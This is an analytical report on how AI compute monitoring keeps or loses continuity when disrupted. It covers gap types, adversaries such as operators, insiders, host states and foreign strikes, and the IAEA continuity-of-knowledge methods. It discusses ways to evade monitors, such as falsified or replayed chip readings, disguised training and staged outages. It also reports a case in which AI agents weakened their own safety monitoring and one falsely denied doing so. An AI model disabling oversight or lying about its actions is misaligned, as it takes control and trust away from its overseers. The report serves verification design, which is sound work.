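# Continuity of AI Compute Monitoring When an Adversary Disrupts It

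## What compute monitoring is and what a gap in it means

Compute monitoring means checking how the owners of large AI data centers use their AI chips. These are specialised processors, such as the Nvidia H100, that developers link together by the thousand to train and run AI models. A government might want monitoring to enforce its own law on AI training, or to find out whether a rival state is keeping a promise to limit training. Researchers have published most of the detailed designs for monitoring since 2023, borrowing freely from nuclear arms control, where inspectors and cameras have done similar work for decades.

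Any monitor can fail by accident or through sabotage. How much the failure matters depends on what the monitor was recording and what else was still running at the time.

### Why large-scale training is visible

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from particular parties. It is quantifiable, because the size of a training run can be measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk.

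AI chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

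Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, although it looked only for large sites. It could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips, but that does not show where the chips are. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, far too little for satellite images to reveal.

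So monitoring suits large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers only large-scale use, which it defines as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and leaves the exact number to policymakers. A lower threshold would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precision than most of the instruments can offer.

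The assumption of a fixed site has become weaker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that advances in distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out one large run together. For that reason, they advised governments to track chips rather than buildings.

These chips are not used only for training, which further complicates monitoring. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, while inference, or running the model, uses the finished numbers to answer requests. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study (both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of powerful AI). If an operator says that a data center only serves customers,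 somebody therefore has to check.

Training and inference leave different traces. A training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out the corrections, and an update that applies them. Inference has only the forward pass. Training across many chips also requires them to exchange data at very high rates, which ordinary text inference does not.

### Declarations and what a verifier does with them

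Baker and colleagues take the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is under scrutiny, either a company or a state answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier checks that computing, and could be a government body or a third party. The prover tells the verifier which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for, and the computing it reports is called declared use.

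A prover can cheat on such a system in several ways, and the paper gives the verifier a task for each. The verifier has to establish that the chips did the declared work and that this work was within the rules, that the known sites did no other substantial work, and that no large site is missing from the list. A prover who wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to beat, so the weakest check roughly determines the strength of the whole regime.

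Compute accounting ties the checks together by comparing the chip-hours a site has available with the declared work the verifier can confirm. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm declared work that used 7 million, only 200,000 remain unexplained, while a prohibited run that needed 2,000 chips for 60 days would take almost 2.9 million. The verifier only has to show that the unexplained remainder is too small to matter, not that nothing illicit happened in it. Any loss of monitoring makes that remainder larger.

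### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

The monitoring layer closest to the computation consists of security features inside the AI chips. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which can then make the chip sign a record of the models, data and code it has processed. A signed statement that hardware produces about itself is called an attestation. But the chip that does the work also produces the evidence about it, individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading manufacturers, and most hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture.

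Network taps are separate devices that copy data passing between chips or servers, or between a data center and the outside. The verifier can then compare this traffic with the declared work. Capturing all traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware. Taps placed farther from the chips are easier to install but record less.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities, such as a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses these measurements to estimate how heavily the chips were used and whether the declared jobs account for that use. These estimates have wide margins of error. This layer also needs a small cluster of trusted computers where the verifier can re-run samples of the declared work.

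The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programs give employees a protected way to report violations, with regular in-person contact to make it harder for an employer to cut them off. Verifiers also interview staff and look for accounts that do not match. National intelligence services gather evidence through human sources, intercepted communications and computer intrusion, and only they can work without much cooperation from the prover. All three layers benefit from the size of AI projects. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on its first Gemini models. All three are weaker if a state restricts a violation to a few well-vetted people, or if the automation of AI research leaves fewer people who know about it.

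Baker and colleagues treat cameras and satellite images as supplements, because neither can reliably complete any of the verifier's tasks. Cameras in a data center show whether someone has moved chips or handled the monitoring equipment, but not what the chips compute. Satellite images help find undeclared buildings, which inspectors then have to enter.

The paper describes the six layers as "largely independent", which is a fair description of how they collect evidence but less true of how they fail. Chips, taps and sensors are all inside the prover's building, so one fire or locked gate can cut the verifier off from all of them. An employee who has gone home could still tell the verifier what they know.

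### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government or treaty body is known to continuously monitor what AI chips are running. Ansari found in April that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. That comparison leaves out China's rules for its own data centers, so the finding is firmest for the other three. The American reporting requirement, however, no longer exists, because President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

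Governments and AI companies have reached several agreements since April, but none moves in this direction. On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board. The standards are voluntary, according to the headline of The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel lets governments talk but doesn't measure anything. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side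 had explained how this would work.

Companies, by contrast, already know a good deal about their own machines. Cloud providers record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing. Ansari rates these records as deployable for governance today, though they cover only each provider's own business and the provider keeps them. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the operator was cooperating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing in chip-hours and disclose how it divides them between research and other purposes. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error at around 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

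Instruments that a verifier could own are still at the laboratory stage. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen open models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip, and it is not yet known how neighbouring chips, cooling or a different chip design would affect it. The November paper *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has the related aim of checking a declaration against the current a chip draws, and its measurements also come from an H200.

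Network taps have not reached that point. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device that sits at the boundary of a data center and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves. The verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps the data, so the verifier learns no secrets unless it later challenges a particular record, and even then the checking happens in a secured facility. The device is still only a design, but Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

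Counting FLOP inside the chip is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take eighteen months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into service would then take another four years. More generally, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Governments could use low-technology monitoring methods almost at once. MIRI says this of inspections and cameras, and Baker and colleagues say it of whistleblower programs. A pause in AI training agreed today would therefore probably involve shutting down data centers, sending in inspectors and watching by satellite, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims any expertise. This fits the rest of the evidence. Confirming that a data center is shut down is far easier than confirming that a busy one is doing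 only what its owner says, and if a monitor fails at one that is shut down, there is less to explain.

Few people work on the harder job. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over a hundred researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. As recently as November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were exploring what the two countries might be able to verify about each other at all. Claims about how AI monitoring behaves under attack therefore rest on designs, small experiments and work from other fields.

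### Four kinds of monitoring gap

A monitoring gap is a period in which the verifier lacks the data it needs to say how a facility's chips were used. The verifier does not need to inspect everything, and no practical scheme does. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier challenges a random sample of the stored records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. Leaving the other records unchecked does not create a gap, since the prover could not know in advance which ones the verifier would choose. But if the device makes no hashes for an hour, that hour is a gap, because no later challenge can cover it.

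Gaps differ in what the verifier knows about them, and the differences affect what it should do.

The simplest kind of gap is a total loss of data, as when power fails or someone cuts a cable and every channel from the site stops transmitting. The verifier at least knows that it is receiving nothing, and usually knows when the loss began. It must restore the instruments and estimate the most that the chips could have done in the meantime. It has also lost what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of authentic information that lets them rely on earlier findings.

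With partial data, some instruments keep working. It is better to check which of the verifier's tasks they still cover than to count them, because even five working instruments out of six can leave a task uncovered. For example, a camera and a satellite image together cannot show whether a declared training run was the one that took place.

False data is harder to deal with because readings still arrive on time and nothing appears to be wrong, even though they don't match what the chips are doing. The cause may be innocent, such as a badly calibrated sensor, but it may also be deliberate. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that software under the operator's control reads the chip's built-in counters, so the operator could invent values or replay old ones, and better analysis software would not help. The remedy is an instrument that the operator does not control. When a verifier discovers false data,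 it seldom knows when the problem began. It has to work backwards to the last reading that another source confirms, and the gap may turn out to be months long.

When a prover turns inspectors away or forbids the repair of a device, the verifier knows who decided to refuse access. Engineers cannot fix this, and the response depends on what the parties agreed beforehand. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, and that the verifier could presume it is a sign of a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption will sometimes be unfair, because a prover may have honest reasons to keep outsiders away from its servers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring equipment can conceal tools for espionage or sabotage.

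We can test these distinctions on a site with 10,000 H100s that draws about 10 megawatts at full load. The verifier has a power meter on the main supply and a network tap at the site boundary. At 2 a.m. the tap stops sending data, and it resumes at noon. The meter shows full load the whole time.

The verifier appears to have partial data, which is still useful. Ten thousand chips running for ten hours could do at most 100,000 chip-hours of work, so that is the upper limit on computing there during the outage. If the power meter's reading had fallen to the level of an idle building, there would be almost no computing to explain. But Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used can distinguish them better, but it is attached to the cables of a single chip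 and takes ten million readings a second. A meter on the main supply measures only the total power used by the building, including air conditioning.

The ceiling of 100,000 chip-hours also leaves out work done before the outage. A tap at the site's boundary mainly monitors what leaves, and Cankaya and colleagues say that their device does not directly prevent covert work, only the removal of its results. If the operator had secretly trained a model during the spring, the model could not have left through the network without leaving a hash while the tap was working, but it could have done so during the ten unrecorded hours. The verifier therefore has to consider anything the site had produced before the outage began at two in the morning, which a power reading from that night would not reveal.

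Whether the verifier can trust a meter reading also depends on who controls the meter. If the verifier owns the meter and has sealed it, the reading is reliable. If the figures reach the verifier through the operator's software, the operator may have fabricated a reading of full load, and what looked like partial data could be false or, for practical purposes, no data at all. The verifier cannot tell from the reading alone whether it is genuine, but might be able to tell from the electricity supplier's own records.

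Suppose, finally, that the verifier sent a technician at three o'clock to look at the tap, and the operator kept her at the gate until noon. The instruments are in the same state as before, but the operator has now refused access and owes an explanation for that, whatever happened to the tap.

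## Who might disrupt monitoring, and why

An operator who delays a technician's access is an obvious suspect when a monitor fails, but other parties also have reasons to interfere. These include individual employees of the operator, the government of the country where the data center is located, foreign militaries, the AI systems running on the chips, and the companies and allied governments that supply the verifier with information. Any of them could cause the same ten-hour gap in monitoring, but they differ in how much else they can cut off and whether they care if the verifier notices.

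### Cheating only when detection is unlikely

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for a party that will break the rules only if it is likely to escape detection. A company that could lose its customers and licence would usually fit this description, and so would a government that values its reputation for keeping treaties.

Suppose such a party gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, it benefits from cheating only if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, or equivalently if *q* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, a 10% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. With one false record in a thousand, the verifier would then need only 106 random checks instead of 3,200.

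*q* falls during a monitoring gap, perhaps almost to zero, so a covert adversary has reason to want one. But causing a gap is risky, because the verifier may find out who did it. A covert adversary will therefore prefer false readings to missing ones, and will prefer an outage that looks like an ordinary fault. It will most prefer a gap that somebody else has caused, so finding out who broke the monitor does not show what the chips were doing during the gap.

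Deterrence of this kind depends on the harm from exposure being large relative to the benefit of success. A government that expects one more training run to give it a lasting military advantage might value that benefit at nine times the harm from exposure, in which case only a detection rate above 90% would deter it. A government already at war or under sanctions may have little left to lose, and it can refuse access openly, as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors.

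### The operator and its staff

The operator has the easiest access to the monitors and often the clearest motive to disrupt them. It may want to hide a prohibited training run, or it may have more ordinary reasons, such as keeping a late project on schedule or protecting trade secrets from a device it did not choose to install.

The operator of a monitored data center can remove or falsify any data it handles, including billing records, chip counters and software logs. It can also interfere with taps and sensors in its building, though with more risk of discovery. It has less influence over the electricity supplier's records and satellite images, and it cannot alter the fingerprints of network traffic that the verifier has already received. Former employees can also still tell the verifier what they know.

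An operator hiding a large training run will want any gap in monitoring to go unnoticed. Weeks of training do not fit into one night's outage, and repeated outages attract attention. The operator could instead disguise the training as other work, but it is hard to say how well that would succeed. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software that recognises AI training against deliberate disguise.

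An insider can do some of the same things without the operator's knowledge. The insider might be a technician whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened, an engineer who thinks the rules are holding back important work, or even an inspector on the verifier's own staff. Insiders can usually disrupt only what their jobs let them reach. Someone who maintains the network can disable a network tap, but probably can't touch a power meter in the electricity company's substation. Most insiders will try to hide what they did to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, although someone leaving in anger may not bother.

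An operator that orders a disruption can blame it on a lone employee, and the verifier may be unable to disprove the story. The usual precaution against insiders is to let fewer people near sensitive equipment, but this also leaves fewer people who could report a violation.

### When the host state is behind it

Several sources of monitoring data that would still work if an operator cheated may fail if its government interferes. A host state might disrupt monitoring to protect a military AI project or because it considers foreign monitoring a breach of its sovereignty. It might also withdraw access to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. It can deny visas to inspectors, cut the site's communications link, and order the electricity company to provide false figures or none.

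A government can also silence people. Events around the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 show how quickly this can happen, although none concerned AI monitoring. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Iran responded to an uprising by blocking most Western media and imposing a near-total communications blackout. Governments across the Gulf detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. An employee at a data center in Iran who wanted to report a violation would have faced the same blackout.

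When a state disrupts monitoring on its own territory, foreign satellites and intelligence services keep working, and the verifier still has any records that left the country earlier. Depending on its aims, the state may act covertly and let the operator report a technical fault, or it may openly announce that the inspectors have to leave.

### What different adversaries can do to the hardware

Ansari's feasibility paper sorts adversaries into three tiers according to what they could do to hardware in their own possession.

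The lowest tier consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for software weaknesses, and existing security features on high-end chips could in principle stop them. But manufacturers designed those features to protect cloud customers from one another, so they do not protect a chip from physical attack by its owner.

The next tier up consists of well-funded non-state groups in countries that leave them alone. They could physically tamper with selected devices, though not on an industrial scale. The top tier consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, which could defeat the protections on almost any individual chip but could not plausibly do so for thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari is more worried that a state might compromise the supply chain, so that every device in a production run leaves the factory with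 the same hidden weakness.

What a verifier should check after an outage depends on who caused it. For example, a network tap might stop sending data at two in the morning and resume at noon. If a company acting alone was responsible, the chips and the tap are probably physically sound, and the verifier can concentrate on software and records. If a well-funded group controlled the site, it had time to open a few devices, so the verifier should examine the hardware before trusting any new readings.

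If a state caused the outage, ten hours was far too short for it to alter 10,000 chips individually. The outage may matter more as a sign of an older weakness in the tap. If that weakness was built in at the factory, every tap from the same production run would have it, including those at sites that have never lost data, and the verifier would have reason to doubt its records from all of them.

Ansari concludes that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes circumvention more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. It should also be tamper-evident, so that if a state attacks its own chips, inspectors can find traces later. Those traces can deter an adversary that wants to stay hidden, but not a state that no longer cares about exposure.

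The tiers are also incomplete. They rank adversaries by money and laboratories, which are a poor guide to motive. With its government's help, a company could move from the bottom tier to the top even if its own finances didn't change. All three tiers also assume that the adversary has physical possession of the hardware, but a foreign air force could disrupt monitoring without it.

### Attack from abroad

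In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third strike landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attacks caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage, and local fire departments shut off the power and the generators while they fought the fires. The attacks disrupted about 60 services of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.

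Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. If one fails, customers can switch to another. The drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates. One zone in Bahrain had a prolonged power outage and continuing connection problems. On March 3, Amazon said that full recovery would depend on restoring the damaged infrastructure and that conditions in the region remained unpredictable. It advised customers to back up critical data and move their applications to other regions.

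It is not known whether the strikes affected any compute monitoring, but they show that a physical attack can end normal operation at several sites within days. Separate buildings with separate power supplies protect well against accidents such as a failed transformer or a burst pipe, which seldom happen in two places at once, but an enemy can deliberately damage several sites at the same time. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several safeguards they had counted as independent. A verifier that kept its backup instruments in a neighbouring data center would be exposed to this risk.

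Amazon first attributed the interruption to connectivity and power problems, and only later confirmed that drones had hit its buildings. The first explanation described the symptoms well enough, but a verifier that received only that message might have recorded the event as a routine fault.

If a monitored data center were bombed, the verifier could lose every instrument inside it, and inspectors might be unable to travel there for weeks. Satellites could still photograph the building, and records already sent elsewhere would be safe. Computing in the damaged parts would probably stop too, whereas if only a communications link were cut, the chips might keep running normally.

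An attacker who sends drones evidently doesn't mind the outage being noticed, and may have no interest in monitoring at all. Network attacks allow subtler aims. A state that dislikes an agreement could disable a rival's monitors to make the rival appear to be cheating, or an attacker could hope that the loss of data would trigger an automatic shutdown. Such an attacker wants the verifier to see the gap but not who caused it. It can reach networked instruments, and perhaps the verifier's own computers, but a sealed recorder with no outside connection should still hold a record of what the chips were doing. The operator in this case is a victim and has good reason to help the verifier recover that record.

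### The AI systems under observation

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, increasingly operate the software they run on. An agent with permission to change that software may also be able to change the monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

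That case involved a company monitoring its own agents, which differs from showing an outside verifier how chips are used. But the two may share software, and an agent could remove a log or an alarm simply because it was in the way, without having set out to deceive anyone. Such an agent might not try to hide the resulting gap, though one that had learned to avoid correction might.

For a verifier, the agent's access matters more than its motive. Anything the agent can alter through its account is at risk, which in a highly automated data center could include most of the operator's records. The verifier's own power meters and network taps should survive if they accept no commands from the operator's network, as should the testimony of any staff who noticed what happened. An honest operator may still give a wrong explanation because it relies on the altered logs, and the agent's own explanation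 is no substitute for records it could not change.

### Suppliers and allies of the verifier

A verifier can also lose its ability to monitor because of decisions on its own side. The companies that sell it satellite images and equipment have other customers, and it gets intelligence from allies with other priorities. The war with Iran is a well-documented example.

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, operates more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. On March 6, 2026, it announced a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and adjacent conflict zones. Images of Iran were exempt, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The delay applied to the Emirates and Bahrain, so anyone using Planet's archive to follow the condition of Amazon's damaged buildings had to wait four days for each new image.

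Within a week Planet had lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates the note to customers to March 9, and CJR dates it to March 11. On April 4, Planet said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all suppliers of satellite images to do the same. Planet's block covered images taken since about March 9. Planet would release some images case by case and withhold the rest until the conflict ended, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

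Planet's stated motive was to keep Iran from using the images to target American and allied personnel. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, doubted that this explained the final step. He told CJR that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem, and guessed that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American supplier, and Iran had its own satellite data. The motive for a disruption can remain in dispute even when the disruption is announced in an email.

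The American government did not have to order satellite companies to withhold images. Their licences allow it to do so, under a provision known as shutter control, but CJR reports that it has never formally used this power. It also has influence as a customer. Some satellite companies get as much as 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence customers, according to Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution.

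Outside analysts mainly lost speed and certainty. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the block removed independent evidence from the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without recent images, his team had to qualify its findings more carefully until it could confirm them visually.

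Some analysts got round the problem by buying images from European, Asian and South American suppliers, or by using free ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Reporters at The Washington Post relied on satellite images that Iran, a party to the war, had chosen to publish, and compared them with older Planet images and lower-resolution Copernicus ones. They identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

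The European substitute was less independent than it looked. Columbro's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that Copernicus delayed images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours in July, again after an American request. In November the European Union said it was restricting its own satellite images of the Middle East to protect European interests, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A verifier that had counted American and European satellites as separate sources would have found that one government's requests could affect both.

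Planet has eased the block, but only partly or briefly. By early July it had restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, as Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. But Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, describes restrictions in November across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On November 30, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at Washington's request.

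Planet's satellites kept taking pictures throughout, so the images released in July still documented damage at nearly 800 military sites in Iran. A broken network tap records no data that could be released later. How much a delay matters also depends on what the verifier needs to know. Pictures that arrive four months late can still reveal a large new data center, which takes longer than that to build, but they cannot confirm that a site is shut down today.

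Governments can withhold information from allies, just as suppliers can from customers. In 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images that the US government had bought, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. A small country that relied on American intelligence to verify an AI agreement could lose that intelligence over a trade dispute.

If a satellite firm stops selling pictures of the area around a data center, the resulting gap is not evidence against the prover. An agreement that treats non-cooperation as a sign of cheating can't fairly apply that presumption to a company with no other connection to the gap. The prover may still learn of the gap as soon as the verifier does. Planet told its customers which areas' images it would withhold and from what date, and a covert adversary could exploit such a notice.

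## Continuity of knowledge, and how it was lost in Iran

A monitoring gap, whoever causes it, may make the verifier lose continuity of knowledge, a problem nuclear inspectors know well. The verifier can then no longer rely on what it established earlier.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors start by counting and measuring the material themselves. Measuring every container again at every visit would take a lot of time and expose people to radiation, so inspectors seal the containers and may leave a camera running in the storage area. If the seals are intact and the recording is complete at the next visit, they can keep using the old measurements.

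The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary defines containment as physical barriers that prevent undetected access, and surveillance as observation by inspectors or recording devices. A sealing system consists of the container, the seal and whatever attaches one to the other. The inspector has to examine all three, because an intact seal would not reveal that someone had reached the contents through a hole in the back of the container.

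*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge*, by Bean, Blair and Pickett, defines continuity of knowledge as having uninterrupted, authentic information about an item or activity that is sufficient for the IAEA to conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful use. Each of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold. A camera may stop for an hour, somebody may replace its recording with an old one, or the camera may work but point at the wrong door.

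The term "continuity of knowledge" was in wide use long before anyone defined it carefully. Blair and Rowe's *A Global Perspective on Continuity of Knowledge* summarises a 2014 panel at which safeguards specialists tried to define it. The panel observed that it is easy to identify when continuity has been lost but hard to establish that it has been maintained.

A break in continuity does not prove wrongdoing. According to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly in a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and measuring the material settles whether anyone has. An inspector who finds a broken seal therefore takes measurements before accusing anyone.

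### How confidence rises and falls

Bean and colleagues treat continuity as a level of confidence between 0 and 100% that changes over time. It is highest just after an inspector has measured the material. It then declines, because each day it becomes more likely that somebody has moved the material or that a monitor has failed unnoticed. A routine check, such as a review of the camera footage, raises it again, while an equipment failure lowers it immediately. Below some threshold, the inspector can no longer rely on the old measurement and has to re-verify, which means establishing the facts again.

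How quickly confidence declines depends on the instruments. A passive seal is a piece of wire or fibre with no electronics, so it provides information only when an inspector examines it. Confidence in it falls between visits and recovers at each one. An active seal tests itself continuously and logs every opening, so confidence in it stays high, with only small dips. Bean and colleagues reproduce an earlier calculation that shows this difference.

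They borrow a rule from audio engineering to decide how often to check. A digital recorder has to sample a sound at no less than twice its highest frequency, because slower sampling loses information and distorts the result. By analogy, an inspector should check at least twice in the time a diversion would take.

Their example is a store of fresh reactor fuel made from low-enriched uranium. They suppose that the operator would need twelve months to divert one "significant quantity", the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount needed for a bomb. For this material, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors should then check the store at least every six months. If they came only once a year, an operator who started the day after an inspection could finish just as they returned. Checks every six months would bring them back when the diversion was half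 done, in time to stop it.

The rule applies separately to each part of a monitoring system. An inspector may need to look at an electronic seal only once a month, but the seal may have to test itself for tampering every millisecond and confirm every few seconds that it can still reach the computer that collects its data. If any of these checks runs too rarely, an intruder could act between one check and the next.

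The schedule can fail if inspectors underestimate how fast an adversary could work. If the operator of the fuel store needed only four months, it could start after one six-monthly inspection and finish before the next. For AI chips, a prohibited training run that needed 60 days would require checks at least every 30 days, but a run spread over more chips would finish sooner and require more frequent checks.

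### Putting numbers on confidence

Bean and colleagues also offer two formulas. The first gives the confidence that a single method, such as a seal, has preserved continuity:

*C* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × …

Each *c* is the confidence contributed by one factor, such as the quality of the first measurement, the time since the last check, the reliability of the equipment or the authentication of the data. Suppose an inspector rates the first measurement at 0.95, the elapsed time at 0.9 and the equipment at 0.9. Confidence in the method is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. If the next inspection is late and the factor for elapsed time drops to 0.7, confidence falls to about 0.60, although nothing has broken. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, which makes sense because a camera with an excellent lens is no use if the inspector cannot tell whether its pictures are genuine.

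The second formula combines several methods into a weighted average:

*C* (overall) = (*w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

The weight *w* expresses how effective each method is. For example, the store might have a seal at 0.77, a failed camera at 0, and a radiation detector at the door at 0.8. If the seal has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, overall confidence is (2 × 0.77 + 0 + 0.8) / 4, or about 0.58. Whether that is enough depends on the threshold, for which Bean and colleagues propose no figure.

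The IAEA's rule for dual containment and surveillance, which Bean and colleagues quote from an earlier edition of the glossary, would lead to a stricter conclusion. When inspectors rely on two devices together, the result is acceptable only if both work as specified, their data agree with the operator's declarations, and there is no sign of tampering. If the seal and the camera form such a pair and the camera fails, continuity is lost and the inspectors have to measure the material again. Bean and colleagues wanted to avoid this "all or nothing" approach. The 2022 glossary describes dual systems without repeating the strict condition, and lists reducing the need for re-verification among their purposes.

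The average has a serious fault of its own. If the store had only the seal, confidence would be 0.77. If the inspectors add a second method that is mediocre but sound, with a score of 0.5 and the same weight, the average drops to about 0.63. A smaller weight would make the drop smaller, but any method that scores below the current average pulls it down. The inspectors could then raise their score by unplugging an instrument, which a measure of confidence shouldn't allow. In the three-method example, leaving the dead camera off the list raises overall confidence from 0.58 to 0.78.

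Adding a redundant method should not lower the chance that continuity was maintained. If each method could establish continuity alone, and if the methods failed independently, the chance that at least one had held would be 1 − (1 − 0.77) × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.95 for the seal, the dead camera and the door detector, with the camera neither raising nor lowering the result.

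But that figure is too optimistic, because a seal and a door detector do not cover exactly the same ways of removing material, and one power cut could stop both the camera and the detector. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make their average "a significant simplification".

Multiplying the factors can also give a more careful inspector a lower score. An inspector who lists ten small doubts and rates each factor at 0.95 gets 0.60, while a colleague who lists only three of them gets 0.86. The paper assumes that the factors are independent "for simplicity" and calls for a rigorous analysis of what each instrument and inspection contributes. Until that analysis is done, the scores are a way of organising judgment. The pattern of slow decline, sudden drops and recovery after a check is better founded, and the IAEA's experience in Iran follows most of it.

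### Iran before the strikes

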